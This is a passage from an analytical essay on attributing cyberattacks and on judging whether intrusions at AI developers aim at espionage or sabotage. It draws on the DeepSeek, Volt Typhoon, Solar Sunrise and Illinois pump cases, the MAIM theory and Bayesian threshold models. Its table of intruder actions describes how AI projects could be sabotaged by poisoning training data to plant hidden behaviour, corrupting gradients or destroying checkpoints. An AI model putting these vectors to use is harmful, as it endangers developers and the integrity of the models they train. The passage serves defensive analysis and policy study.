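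The Chinese security firm XLab, which had monitored the attacks, reported the narrower finding that the addresses used for password guessing were all in the United States (Global Times' *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* (2025)). Half of them were exits of virtual private networks (VPNs), which relay a customer's traffic so that it seems to come from somewhere else. The flood traffic that XLab was still seeing came mostly from the United States, Singapore, the Netherlands, Germany and China itself. Another Chinese firm, NSFOCUS, found that only 20 per cent of the attack infrastructure was in the United States, with 17 per cent in Britain and 9 per cent in Australia (*The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* (2025)).

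So state media presented XLab's claim about one part of the attack as a claim about all of it. Even the narrower claim does not show who was responsible, because the attackers used methods that put other people's addresses in DeepSeek's logs.

| Method | Main dates in January | Address that DeepSeek would see |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection flood | 20 and 22–26 | A server that was tricked into replying to DeepSeek |
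| Proxy flood | 27–28 | A relay that passed on the attacker's requests |
| Password guessing | 28 | A VPN exit in half the cases |
| Botnet flood | 30 | A hijacked device, such as a home router |

In a reflection flood, the attacker sends a short request to a server, such as one that other computers use to set their clocks, and forges DeepSeek's address as the sender. The server then sends a much longer reply to DeepSeek. If thousands of servers do this at once, the replies flood DeepSeek and fill its logs with the addresses of machines whose owners have done nothing wrong. The American addresses justified asking American hosting companies and VPN providers for their records, but not accusing anyone.

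XLab also noted that the attacks of 28 January peaked between three and four in the morning in Beijing, which was early afternoon on the US east coast but also evening in western Europe. This is the same kind of evidence as the office hours in the Claude case, but much weaker, since it covers only one hour of one night.

On 30 January XLab identified two of the attackers' tools as HailBot and RapperBot, which are botnets (networks of hijacked devices) for hire (Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* (2025)). Xiao Xinguang, the head of the Chinese security firm Antiy, told the newspaper Huanqiu that RapperBot's makers showed signs of an American cultural background. He also thought HailBot's makers were hostile to China, because their code contained text meant to smear the country. Early samples printed the words "hail china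 mainland", according to Antiy's *Analysis of Three Variants of the HailBot Botnet Attacking DeepSeek*. An American analyst might have read the same words as a Chinese patriot's boast. They are poor evidence for either reading, because anyone could have added them to the code.

Xiao may have been right about RapperBot. In August 2025 the US Department of Justice charged Ethan Foltz, a 22-year-old from Oregon, as its alleged administrator. Chinese media could fairly have said that an American had allegedly run one of the botnets that attacked DeepSeek. But the charges describe a business that sold attacks to customers, and ClearanceJobs reports that the botnet also struck the US Defense Department's network at least three times, which would be unlikely if the US government were running it.

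Investigators may never learn who paid for the attack on DeepSeek. Foltz admitted wiping the botnet's logs about once a week, according to Krebs on Security (2025), and the surviving data that prosecutors described starts in April, more than two months after the attack. The customer could have been a competitor, a vandal or a government. DeepSeek never publicly named a suspect.

### China's counter-accusation over Volt Typhoon

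In May 2023 the United States and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) accused Chinese state hackers, whom Microsoft had named Volt Typhoon, of breaking into American critical infrastructure. US intelligence agencies say the group was securing access for attacks in a crisis or conflict, according to MeriTalk.

China answered with a counter-accusation in three reports that its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC) published in 2024 with partners including the Chinese security company 360. The third called Volt Typhoon "a political farce" staged by the US government, in the words of Xinhua's *'Volt Typhoon' a political farce staged by US govt, finds Chinese probe* (2024). It alleged that US agencies run false flag operations to frame other countries. The alleged motives were larger budgets and the protection of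 US surveillance powers. CVERC (2024) also said that more than fifty experts from various countries had contacted it and believed that the United States and Microsoft lacked effective evidence against China.

Much of the third report is about what US agencies have done elsewhere. Sharwood, a journalist at The Register, notes that it cites the surveillance programmes exposed by Edward Snowden and Marble, a CIA tool for disguising the origin of its hacking that WikiLeaks revealed in 2017. Both existed, and Marble is reasonable evidence that Russia is not the only country that would want to disguise its operations. But the report treats the United States' ability to stage such an operation as proof that it did. The same reasoning would make China responsible for any intrusion it was able to carry out.

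Chinese officials have given a second account. The day after the third report, a spokeswoman said that Volt Typhoon was "in fact an international ransomware group" (Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Spokesperson’s Remarks on Report Revealing Truths of US Hyping* (2024)). The two accounts are consistent if the United States knowingly blamed China for a criminal gang's work, but they conflict if American agencies carried out the intrusions themselves.

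The ransomware explanation fits the evidence poorly. In February 2024 the Five Eyes agencies reported that the group had kept its access to some victims for at least five years. It mostly used tools already present on their systems, which makes an intruder harder to notice. Criminals sometimes wait for a buyer, but a ransomware gang is unlikely to go five years without demanding money. The FBI had also obtained court permission to remove malware from hundreds of American routers that the group used as relays. Inventing the group would have required forging evidence on many privately owned machines and keeping everyone involved silent.

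All this is good evidence that the intrusions were real and that criminals were not behind them. The evidence against the Chinese state is less direct, because the governments have kept secret much of what links the group to Beijing. US media reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had indicated responsibility at a private meeting the previous December and had connected the attacks to US military support for Taiwan. China called this "complete disinformation" (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on U.S. Media’s Distorted and False Report*, 2025). Such an admission would be close to a confession, but outsiders have no record of the meeting. China's responsibility is still by far the best explanation, and CVERC's alternative would need evidence about these particular intrusions to compete with it.

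### How much a false flag can excuse

A denial provides almost no evidence about who was responsible. If a state denies every accusation, guilty or not, its denial has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the probability that it was responsible. For the same reason, an official should not treat a familiar-sounding denial as a sign of guilt.

Known false flags make a denial easier to believe because they show that forgery is possible. Russian officers copied a North Korean group's code into Olympic Destroyer, and Turla worked through Iranian and Pakistani hackers' servers. A Chinese official who says that somebody could have imitated Chinese hackers is correct. Analysts should allow for that possibility when they estimate how often a trace is forged. In the worked example with one code mark, raising the forging rate from 1 to 10 per cent cut the probability that the state was responsible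 from 83 to 56 per cent.

The possibility of a false flag should lower confidence in an attribution only as far as the case depends on evidence that an outsider could forge. For example, the possibility that working hours were forged doesn't discredit an intercepted order. Anyone who claims that a particular operation was a false flag also has the burden of proving it. Kaspersky did so in the Olympic case by proving that the header was forged, but CVERC has done nothing comparable for Volt Typhoon.

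The same standard should apply to accusations from every side. An American who dismisses the DeepSeek claim because IP addresses are easy to disguise should also give little weight to the attackers' nine-to-six working day in the Claude case.

### What could make an attribution easier to believe

Publishing indicators is the quickest remedy. If Anthropic had published the addresses in the operators' network, the targets and other security firms could have searched their records for them and checked for overlap with earlier Chinese campaigns. A list of the operators' tools would have helped much less, because most were widely available. The group would also have learned from publication which servers to abandon, and perhaps how Anthropic had recognised them. That risk seems acceptable once a company has banned the accounts, and Anthropic included indicators for several other operations in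 its September 2026 report.

Publishing indicators would have made less difference in the other two disputes. XLab had already said enough to show that the American addresses proved little, but state media left out the details that were inconvenient. Volt Typhoon left few distinctive files to publish because it used its victims' own tools. Releasing the evidence that ties it to Beijing might have persuaded some neutral governments, but the United States could have lost a source inside the operation as a result.

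Replication by a rival firm is more persuasive because a competitor has an incentive to find mistakes, though it is difficult when only one company holds the logs. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They’re Happening* (2026) points out that Anthropic caught the campaign only because it happened on Anthropic's own platform. But Graham testified that the company had shared indicators with other leading AI developers. One of them could have said publicly whether it had seen the same network and whether it agreed with the attribution to China, just as matching records from OpenAI and Hugging Face settled who had broken into Hugging Face. Such a statement might have taken a few weeks and revealed very little.

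Replication worked in the DeepSeek case, where anyone who checked could see that NSFOCUS's figures contradicted the claim that all the addresses were American. With Volt Typhoon, the results mostly divided along national lines, with Microsoft on one side and 360 on the other. In the Sony case, the firms that disagreed with the FBI added confusion, and at least one of them seems to have relied on a tainted source.

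Governments can also support an attribution with a joint statement. Ukraine blamed Russia soon after the NotPetya attack of June 2017, and Russia denied it. When the Five Eyes countries made the same accusation in February 2018, it carried much more political weight, although they published little evidence. Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, argued that attribution becomes more certain as more states take part. This is true only if they bring evidence of their own, because allies that rely on the same intercepted message still have only one source.

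A joint statement could have helped in the Claude case, because the targets included foreign government agencies that could have checked their own networks. But it would have taken months to negotiate, and the agencies would have had to admit they had been attacked. In the DeepSeek case, states could honestly have said only that the customer was unknown. Volt Typhoon already had a joint attribution, and Beijing rejected it. When Spain and other countries joined a 2025 advisory on Salt Typhoon, a related set of accusations about telecommunications networks, China accused Washington of "ganging up with allies" (Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the US Ganging up with Allies* (2025)). Joint statements are probably more useful for persuading undecided governments than for persuading the accused.

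The most ambitious proposal, made in RAND's *Stateless Attribution* (2017), is an independent consortium of technical and policy experts that would exclude governments, investigate major incidents at a victim's request and publish its findings. Egloff would like universities to do more attribution, since they have less to gain from an accusation than firms or governments. The legal scholar Kristen Eichensehr has instead defended a decentralised system, in which many governments, companies and researchers make their own attributions and can correct one another.

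RAND's design protects the body's independence but deprives it of the best evidence. Intelligence services would be reluctant to show intercepted messages to a panel of foreign experts, so the panel could probably have confirmed that the Volt Typhoon intrusions happened but might not have been able to name China. It could have explained the problem with DeepSeek's American addresses within days, but only if DeepSeek had asked for help and Beijing had allowed the company to share its logs. The panel's members would also need to come from countries that distrust each other, which would make them slower to agree and easier for a government to pressure.

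The Claude case would have suited such a body best, because a single private company held much of the evidence and could have decided to share it. Reviewers bound to secrecy could have examined the disguised network, checked the dates of the holiday and reported how confident they were without publishing the details. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI similarly brought in outside reviewers, but it chose them itself. Developers could avoid this weakness by agreeing on a panel before an intrusion happens, with some members whom a Chinese company would also accept.

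## Judging whether the intruder was preparing sabotage

Even after everyone accepts that a rival state was behind an intrusion at an AI developer, the government still has to work out what the rival wanted. The most alarming possibility is that it was preparing to damage or stop the developer's work, and an official can come to believe this before anyone has found damage.

### From a foothold to a suspected plot

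The belief that a rival was preparing sabotage can build up in stages, each of which needs its own evidence. The developer finds an intruder's foothold in its systems, and investigators blame a rival. Engineers then report that someone with this access could have corrupted or stopped a training run, and officials conclude that the rival was preparing to do so.

| Stage | Evidence it needs | How it can go wrong |
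|---|---|---|
| Someone has a foothold | Logs or malware that show unauthorised access | The access belongs to a contractor or to the developer's own AI agent |
| A rival state is responsible | Traces that are hard to forge, preferably with intelligence from outside the network | A criminal, a teenager or an impostor broke in |
| The access would allow sabotage | A check of what the stolen account could change | The account could read files but not alter them |
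| The rival was preparing sabotage | Altered files, destructive code, orders or plans | The rival was spying, or had not decided what to do |

Engineers can often establish what the intruder's access allowed within a day or two by checking the stolen account's permissions. This may be the most solid finding in the case, so it is easy to rely on too heavily. Access alone does not show that the intruder planned sabotage, just as a night cleaner's master key does not show that the cleaner planned arson. But in a briefing, "they could have wiped the cluster" can easily become "they were going to wipe the cluster", especially if the briefing has just named a hostile state.

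### Why spying and attack begin alike

Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) explains why the purpose of an intrusion is so hard to see. The title adapts the security dilemma, an old idea from international relations in which a state that arms to protect itself frightens its neighbours. A review in Lawfare divides the argument into three parts. A state that wants the option of a cyberattack has to break into the target in advance. A state that wants the best possible defence also has to break into other states' networks. And states find intrusions into their own networks threatening, even though they do the same to others.

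*The Cybersecurity Dilemma in a Nutshell*, a book summary on an online forum, lists the early stages of a cyberattack, including choosing a target, developing tools, getting authorisation, breaking in and setting up a way to send commands. A spy must do all of this too. The difference appears later, when the spy copies files and the attacker damages something, so a defender who catches an intruder early may not be able to tell which one it is. The tools don't help much either, because the software states use for espionage can easily serve for an attack, as ISSF's scholarly roundtable on the book notes.

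Some intruders break in for defensive reasons. Buchanan describes how the NSA responded to a group of Chinese hackers it called BYZANTINE CANDOR. According to a document Edward Snowden leaked, the NSA broke into five of the computers they worked from and learned whom they planned to target and which tools they were using, which helped it protect American networks. If the Chinese had discovered the NSA on those computers, they could not have been sure it had come only to watch. The Council on Foreign Relations summary *Cybersecurity Dilemma* warns that such a misreading could raise tension even if neither state wishes the other harm. A state might break into a rival's AI developer for a similar reason, perhaps to find out how well a new model can attack its own networks.

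A state can build and test a missile at home, but it has to do much of the preparation for a serious cyberattack inside the target's network. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), an article on a possible crisis between the United States and China, gives the example of the hackers who cut off power in parts of Ukraine in 2015 after long reconnaissance of the network. Some evidence suggests that they began as spies and only later decided to attack. If so, an investigator who had caught them early and called them spies would have been right at the time.

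For the same reason, a state that is only spying cannot prove it. It will be reluctant to admit to the intrusion, and a promise not to misuse the access would be worth little because the state could change its mind without the victim noticing.

The article lists some clues to an intruder's purpose, none of them conclusive. If malware starts contacting its operators more often, they may be about to use it, although routine spying can produce the same traffic. Small tests of an attack are more worrying. An intruder who made little effort to hide may have meant to act soon. The type of network is also a clue, since industrial control systems are more likely to attract someone preparing an attack than someone collecting intelligence.

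Several factors could lead officials to assume sabotage when the evidence leaves doubt. If they are already in a dispute with the rival, an intrusion seems to confirm its hostility. People who are surprised by an act are more likely to think it was deliberate. The specialists who would recognise an intrusion as routine may also be absent when ministers discuss it. The article presents these explanations as plausible but unproven, and also considers that leaders might instead dismiss the threat as bluster.

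Moonlight Maze, the espionage campaign of the late 1990s that US investigators attributed to Russia, is an example of the pessimistic reading. Richard Clarke, a senior White House security official, called it "cyberwar reconnaissance". John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, told members of Congress that the country was "in the middle of a cyber war". The attribution was probably right, and Clarke's phrase was defensible because reconnaissance comes before an attack. But the intruders were collecting information, and calling that a war assumed a purpose that nobody had yet established.

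Nuclear strategists worry about a similar inference. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* describes a conflict in which the United States wrongly concludes that Russia is launching a cyberattack on the US missile-warning system. The United States might then infer that Russia is trying to weaken US missile defences before a nuclear strike.

### Teenagers mistaken for Iraq

The analysis of Solar Sunrise, a set of intrusions that some US officials blamed on Iraq in 1998, went wrong at more than one stage. Between 1 and 26 February, intruders broke into unclassified military computers through a flaw in Solaris, a widely used operating system (National Security Archive, 2023). Iraq had just declared three sites off limits to UN weapons inspectors, and by 6 February the United States was sending about 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Persian Gulf. Some of the intruders' traffic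 passed through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the few gateways into Iraq.

Hamre called the intrusions the "most organized and systematic" attack the Pentagon had seen. Michael Vatis ran the FBI-based centre that protected critical infrastructure from such attacks. In *NIPC Cyber Threat Assessment* (1999), he told a Senate subcommittee that the timing of the intrusions and their links to Gulf internet providers led many people to believe that Iraq was responsible.

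Officials also had a theory about what Iraq wanted with the computers, which held logistics, administration and accounting data that the military needed to move its forces. General John Campbell, who ran information operations for the Joint Staff, worried that disabling one part of this system would delay a deployment. *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*, a Pentagon news story (Kozaryn, 1998), reported that defence officials thought the pattern might be the early stage of a computer attack.

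The evidence for all this was thin. The Pentagon had told administrators the previous December to fix the Solaris flaw, so the intruders did not need a state's resources to exploit it. According to *Nervous System*, the consultancy BRG's column on the history of computing, an NSA hacker who had planned a mock attack of this kind thought the real intrusions seemed aimless. On 26 February 1998, Democracy Now!'s *Hackers Mount Electronic Assault on U.S. Military Computer Systems* relayed a Washington Post report that officials had found no evidence that the intruders were trying to disrupt the Gulf deployment.

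Investigators found the intruders by letting them continue under supervision. According to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*, they sought nine court orders to follow the trail through servers in several countries. Meanwhile, they kept the intruders out of new systems and steered them to ones they had already broken into, where there was nothing useful to download. The trail ended at a house in Cloverdale, California. The intruders were two 16-year-old boys, one of whom said he had done it for "the power". Their mentor was Ehud Tenenbaum, an Israeli teenager known as "The Analyzer".

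It is hard to tell how firmly officials believed that Iraq was behind the intrusions. Hamre said in March, when he already knew who the intruders were, that after about a week officials had thought they were probably ordinary hackers but could not be sure because of the overseas connections. The FBI's *Solar Sunrise Computer Intrusion* (1998), a memo to its field offices dated 18 February, reported that the scale and timing of the intrusions had "raised major concerns" at the Defense Department. Both accounts could be true, since officials could have thought ordinary hackers were the most likely explanation and still worried a great deal about Iraq.

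Much of the case against Iraq rested on a coincidence of dates. But Hamre also said that people had been trying to get into the Pentagon's computers every day for years. With so many attempts, some successful intrusion was likely to coincide with any crisis. AI developers are popular targets too, and one of them may well discover an intruder in the same week its government falls out with a rival country over chip exports. The timing would be decent evidence only if the intrusion had also begun that week.

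### A holiday log-in and a broken pump

In the Illinois water pump case, no one had broken in. On 10 November 2011 the Illinois Statewide Terrorism and Intelligence Center, which shares threat information between agencies, issued a report titled "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion". It alleged that someone using a Russian internet address had got into a small water district's control system and switched the system on and off until a pump burned out. The report, which also mentioned stolen credentials, soon leaked to the press.

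ICS-CERT, the US government's team for industrial control systems, heard about the report on 16 November. It asked for the log file and found nothing there to support the claim, so it sent people to the site, where they interviewed staff, inspected the equipment and collected more records. In its *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011), published on 23 November, ICS-CERT said that it and the FBI had found no evidence of an intrusion, stolen credentials or malicious traffic from Russia.

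The log-in from Russia was real, though. Associated Press (2011) reported that Jim Mimlitz, an American contractor who worked on the system, had connected to it while on holiday there, five months before the pump failed. Investigators saw that the log-in was under his name and assumed someone had stolen his password, but they didn't call him to check.

Wired's *Comedy of Errors Led to False ‘Water-Pump Hack’ Report* could not establish who first connected the log-in with the pump's failure. It may have been a computer repairman who looked at the system, or the intelligence centre. Whoever it was inferred sabotage from only two facts, a log-in from a Russian address and a broken pump.

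The published correction left open who had spread the mistake. According to Reason's *DHS Spread False Report of Hacking of Water Pump*, a Senate inquiry found that the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office had passed the same false claims to Congress and the intelligence community, while the department was publicly blaming the Illinois centre for them.

This could easily happen at an AI developer. An engineer visits her parents in Beijing and logs in to a training cluster to check on a job. Five months later a large training run fails, as training runs sometimes do, and someone searching the logs for a cause finds a connection from China. The pump investigators took 13 days from the first report to clear up a case at one small utility. An AI developer has far more log-ins to check, and if its government classifies the inquiry, the engineer who could explain the connection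 might never hear about it.

### What an intruder's actions suggest

An investigator at an AI developer can learn more from what the intruder did than from what the intruder could have done with that access. The table covers four common findings.

| Finding | What it suggests | Another explanation | What would point to sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intruder read or copied the weights | Theft | A saboteur was studying the model | Someone also altered the stored weights |
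| The intruder changed training data | Sabotage, or an attempt to give the model a hidden behaviour | The data was only a way in | Small changes throughout data that the model will train on |
| The intruder altered code | Little, until someone reads the new code | A spy was hiding or collecting passwords | Code that spoils calculations or stops machines |
| The intruder had administrator access | Very little | Almost any capable intruder wants it | Attempts to destroy backups or reach the cooling system |

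Copying the weights is the clearest sign of theft because it gives a thief most of what they want. A saboteur usually needs to change something, so the most useful distinction in the logs is between reading and writing files. This distinction isn't perfect, because spies also change files when they delete log entries or install software to keep their access.

An intruder may tamper with training data for reasons other than sabotage. The intruder at Hugging Face, for example, uploaded a malicious dataset only to run code on the machine that processed it. Investigators therefore need to check whether the developer would have trained a model on the altered data. If so, the intruder may have wanted to make the model worse, or to make it behave in a way they could exploit later. A spy might want exploitable behavior as much as a saboteur would. Even clear damage doesn't show that a state was responsible,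 because an insider can also cause it, as ByteDance accused its own intern of doing.

Altered code can provide the strongest evidence of planned sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, lists ways to disrupt an AI project, including corrupting gradients (the corrections that training applies to a model's weights) and interfering with the software that handles faulty processors. A spy has little use for code that does either. If investigators find such code, they can stop arguing about whether the access could have been used for sabotage and ask who put the code there.

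Tampering with backups can also be a sign of sabotage. Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, so that they can resume after a failure. Someone who wants to set the project back by months has to destroy or corrupt these copies, whereas a thief only needs to read one. But ransomware gangs also destroy backups, because a victim who can restore its files has less reason to pay.

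Investigators who find no tampering cannot be certain that there was none. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training results are hard to predict even without bugs, which makes it easier for an attacker to degrade them slightly without being noticed. A developer can compare its stored data and weights with offline copies, and repeat part of the training with clean code. But two runs without tampering may also differ slightly, so a small discrepancy does not prove sabotage. Because training is unpredictable, investigators can also mistake an ordinary disappointing result for sabotage.

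The state behind an intrusion may also not have decided yet between spying and sabotage. It may have ordered its hackers to get in and stay there, and left that choice for later. Finding the order would show that the state wanted the option of sabotage, but an official who called it a plan would be overstating what the state had decided.

### How MAIM changes the starting point

Before investigators look at any of these findings, they have some idea of how likely a rival is to attempt sabotage. Accepting the theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would raise that estimate. In proposing it, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will not allow a rival to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect states to start with espionage, use it to identify targets, and then covertly sabotage threatening projects.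 States could later turn to open cyberattacks and even missile strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this the default situation between AI powers, and advise states to improve their ability to attack AI projects through cyberspace.

An official who accepts this will see a spy's foothold as the start of a familiar sequence. The paper's example of an escalation ladder also makes theft look worse, because it puts espionage against staff communications and devices on the lowest rung and the theft of weights on the next, alongside covert attacks that degrade training. A commenter who defended the paper online argued that stealing weights is arguably a way of "maiming" a rival, because it narrows the gap between the two states. If governments adopted this usage, two officials could agree on every fact about a theft and still disagree about whether it was sabotage.

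The paper says each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, so that a cyberattack "cannot be misread and cause needless escalation". This might help a state that has attacked and wants its rival to see the attack as limited. It would help much less if the state was only spying, because the better known its readiness to sabotage is, the more reason its victim has to suspect sabotage. The paper's proposals for inspections and greater transparency seem more useful here, since a state that can inspect a rival's project has less need to break in.

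Critics doubt that rivals could see each other's projects well enough. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines the United States noticing that China is stockpiling advanced chips. American officials conclude that China is surging ahead and prepare to sabotage its projects, when it is only building a national cloud-computing service. Arnold worries about misjudging how advanced a rival is, but the same poor visibility would also produce more suspicious footholds, because states that cannot see enough will spy more. Arnold also notes the fine line between spying to monitor a rival's progress and stealing secrets to overtake it.

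Wildeford and Delaney write in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that it is unclear which AI developments would provoke sabotage, and that attacks could be hard to attribute. A state may therefore not know which rival its AI project has alarmed, or why.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility is a problem for any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that clearer communication and verification would reduce it. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it is less help to a government that has found an intruder's foothold before any of those measures exist.

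They reply that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, since the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if nobody can tell who would carry it out. That may be true of deterrence, but a victim will still want to know who was responsible, and it would have many more occasions to guess wrong if states tolerated anonymous sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja also remark that intelligence agencies and cyber commands spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it even when little is at stake. If so, a foothold at an AI developer is more likely to be part of a contingency plan than an optimist might think. It is also weaker evidence that an attack is coming, because the state would have made the same preparations when little was at stake.

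Barnett and Scher (2025) also argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that for threats of sabotage to keep the peace, AI projects would need security strong enough to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing models but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the projects. Developers may not be able to achieve that balance. If their security is slightly too weak, the intruders will include people like the boys from Cloverdale, and the developers' governments will be expecting saboteurs.

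### Turning suspicion into a number

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a roughly 25 per cent chance that MAIM will describe what happens. This is the product of three estimates: a 70 per cent chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence; a 60 per cent chance that, if China expects this, its sabotage will delay American AI by at least six months; and a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down if that delay occurs.

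These are one researcher's judgements about the coming years. The 60 per cent is the chance that China will carry out serious sabotage at some point under particular conditions, and an official could misuse it badly by treating it as the chance that a given Chinese foothold is meant for sabotage. If a state has 50 footholds at AI developers and intends to use two of them to disrupt training, it is certain to attempt sabotage, but the chance that any one foothold is meant for it is only 4 per cent.

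The chance that the rival broke in and was preparing sabotage is the chance that it broke in, multiplied by the chance that it was preparing sabotage if it did. The next table shows this calculation with illustrative numbers. In the earlier example with one code mark, the chance that the rival was responsible was 56 per cent if some other intruders forged the mark, and 88 per cent if none did.

| Chance that the rival broke in | Chance that it was preparing sabotage, if it broke in | Chance that the rival was preparing sabotage |
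|---|---|---|
| 56% | 20% | 11% |
| 88% | 20% | 18% |
| 56% | 50% | 28% |
| 88% | 50% | 44% |

In the top row, there is also a 45 per cent chance that the rival was only spying and a 44 per cent chance that someone else broke in. An analyst using the US intelligence vocabulary would call sabotage by the rival "very unlikely".

The bottom row describes an official who ignores forgery and, having read about MAIM, thinks a foothold is as likely to be for sabotage as for spying. This official's estimate of the chance of sabotage by the rival is four times as high, although the intruder has left the same traces. The assumption about intent multiplies the estimate by 2.5, and ignoring forgery multiplies it by about 1.6. The two errors also tend to occur together, since someone who fears the rival is likely to set both numbers too high.

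Even so, the result is below one half, so the same vocabulary would label it "unlikely", and a minister who hears that sabotage is "unlikely" may relax more than a 44 per cent chance justifies. But if ministers are told only that the rival was "very likely" responsible and that the access would have allowed sabotage, they may never realise that the most alarming explanation is probably wrong.

Evidence from the intruder's actions can greatly change the estimated chance that it was preparing sabotage. Suppose analysts start at 20 per cent and learn that the intruder had administrator access. If 80 per cent of states preparing sabotage would get such access, and 60 per cent of those only spying, the chance rises to just 25 per cent. Suppose they instead find code that corrupts gradients, which investigators would find in 20 per cent of cases of planned sabotage and 1 per cent of cases of spying.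 The likelihood ratio is then 20, and the chance rises to 83 per cent. If they search and find no such code, the chance falls only to 17 per cent, because most saboteurs in this example would not have installed it yet or would have hidden it well.

All of these figures apply only if the rival did break in. Destructive code should also make analysts reconsider who was responsible, because an impostor who wants two states to fight has good reason to plant it.

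### Whether a government has drawn this conclusion about an AI developer

No government has announced, after any of the intrusions at AI developers described so far, that a rival was preparing to sabotage an AI project. American complaints about China and AI companies have mostly concerned copying, either by stealing files or by distillation.

The January 2025 attack on DeepSeek is the closest example, because Chinese state media said it came from the United States. But nobody reported a foothold in the systems where DeepSeek trained its models.

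Evidence from other fields is also scarce. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* acknowledges that scholars have yet to find a state that mistook spying for preparation and used force as a result. Solar Sunrise and the Illinois pump show only that officials can hold the mistaken belief for days or weeks, and neither involved AI. A public case involving an AI developer may have attracted little notice. A government might also have kept one secret, since announcing its conclusion would reveal to its rival which foothold it had found and lead its own public to expect a response.

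## Deciding how to respond before the culprit is certain

A government that sees an 11 per cent chance that a rival was preparing to sabotage its AI project is probably dealing with a spy or with somebody else's break-in. It may still decide to act against the rival, and that decision may be right by its own calculations if it thinks ignoring real sabotage would be far worse than punishing an innocent state.

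### How sure a government needs to be

Let F be the cost of acting against a rival that was not preparing sabotage, and M the cost of failing to act against one that was. If p is the probability that the rival was preparing sabotage, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when

p > F ÷ (F + M)

Suppose missing real sabotage would be four times as bad as a mistaken response, so F is 1 and M is 4. The threshold for responding is then 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20 per cent, and an 11 per cent suspicion is not enough. If M is 10, the threshold falls to about 9 per cent and the same suspicion is enough, even though the evidence about the intruder has not changed. An 11 per cent suspicion becomes enough when M is about eight times F.

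An official who believes that the first state to build superintelligence will dominate all others will set M very high, because a delay of a few months could decide which state that is. If M is 100, the threshold is 1 per cent, and almost any unexplained foothold would justify action. The same belief also makes sabotage seem more likely to begin with, so the official starts out more suspicious and needs less certainty to act.

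But the belief should raise F as well. If the rival also thinks that an AI lead would be decisive, it will see an attack on its projects as an attempt to stop it from competing. If F and M both rise tenfold, from 1 and 4 to 10 and 40, the threshold stays at 20 per cent.

M should also include only the harm that the response would prevent. Suppose M is 10, but the developer could avoid nine tenths of that harm by removing the intruder and restoring clean copies of its model. Retaliation could then prevent only the remaining 1, so the threshold for retaliating is 50 per cent. Officials who compare retaliation with doing nothing will overlook this.

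### The option of waiting

The rule compares acting now with never acting, but a government can usually wait. With a suspicion of 11 per cent, F at 1 and M at 10, acting at once has an expected loss of 0.89. Suppose another week of investigation would establish the truth, and a rival that is preparing sabotage has a 5 per cent chance of carrying it out that week. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.11 × 0.05 × 10, or about 0.06. Acting at once would be better only if that chance were above about 80 per cent.

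An investigation may not find the answer. If it has only an even chance of doing so, and the government will act anyway if it fails, the expected loss from waiting is about 0.5, still well below 0.89.

Governments may feel that they cannot wait because they could lose the ability to respond. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* explains that a state that fears cyber threats to its nuclear weapons could feel pressure to use the weapons before losing them, regardless of how effective the threats are. A government with a foothold in its rival's training cluster might feel similar pressure, since the rival could find and remove the foothold any day. The government should ask whether waiting would make sabotage more likely or would only make retaliation harder.

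### How one suspect can hide behind another

The threshold rule assumes the rival's behaviour is fixed, but potential intruders also consider how likely they are to be blamed. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) modelled this mathematically in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*.

The model has one defender and several potential attackers. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack, and that attacker decides whether to take it. The defender then sees a signal, such as a server's location or the style of some malicious code. The signal may be a false alarm, miss a real attack, or point to the wrong attacker. The defender knows how often each of these errors happens and uses Bayes' rule to estimate how likely each suspect is to be guilty. It then decides whom to retaliate against, if anyone.

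An attacker gains something from attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender gains y from retaliating, whether or not the suspect is guilty, but loses 1 if the suspect is innocent. Retaliation is therefore worthwhile when y is greater than the probability that the suspect is innocent. This is equivalent to the threshold rule with M equal to y and F equal to 1 − y. If y is 0.8, the defender will retaliate when the suspect is more than 20 per cent likely to be guilty.

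When one suspect attacks more often, suspicion of the others falls. Suppose only states A and B could be responsible, and the signal fits both equally well. If they attack equally often, each is 50 per cent likely to be responsible for any given attack. If A then starts attacking three times as often as B, the probability that B is responsible falls to 25 per cent. A defender that must be 40 per cent sure before retaliating will stop retaliating against B, which can then attack more freely. In the model, when one attacker becomes more aggressive, all the others attack at least as often as before.

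Baliga and colleagues use this result to criticise the US decision in 2018 to focus its cyber strategy on China and Russia. Other attackers can hide behind the two main suspects, and as they attack more, China and Russia become less suspect. The same could happen at AI developers. If American officials assume that China is behind every theft of model weights, a Russian or allied intelligence service has less to fear from stealing them.

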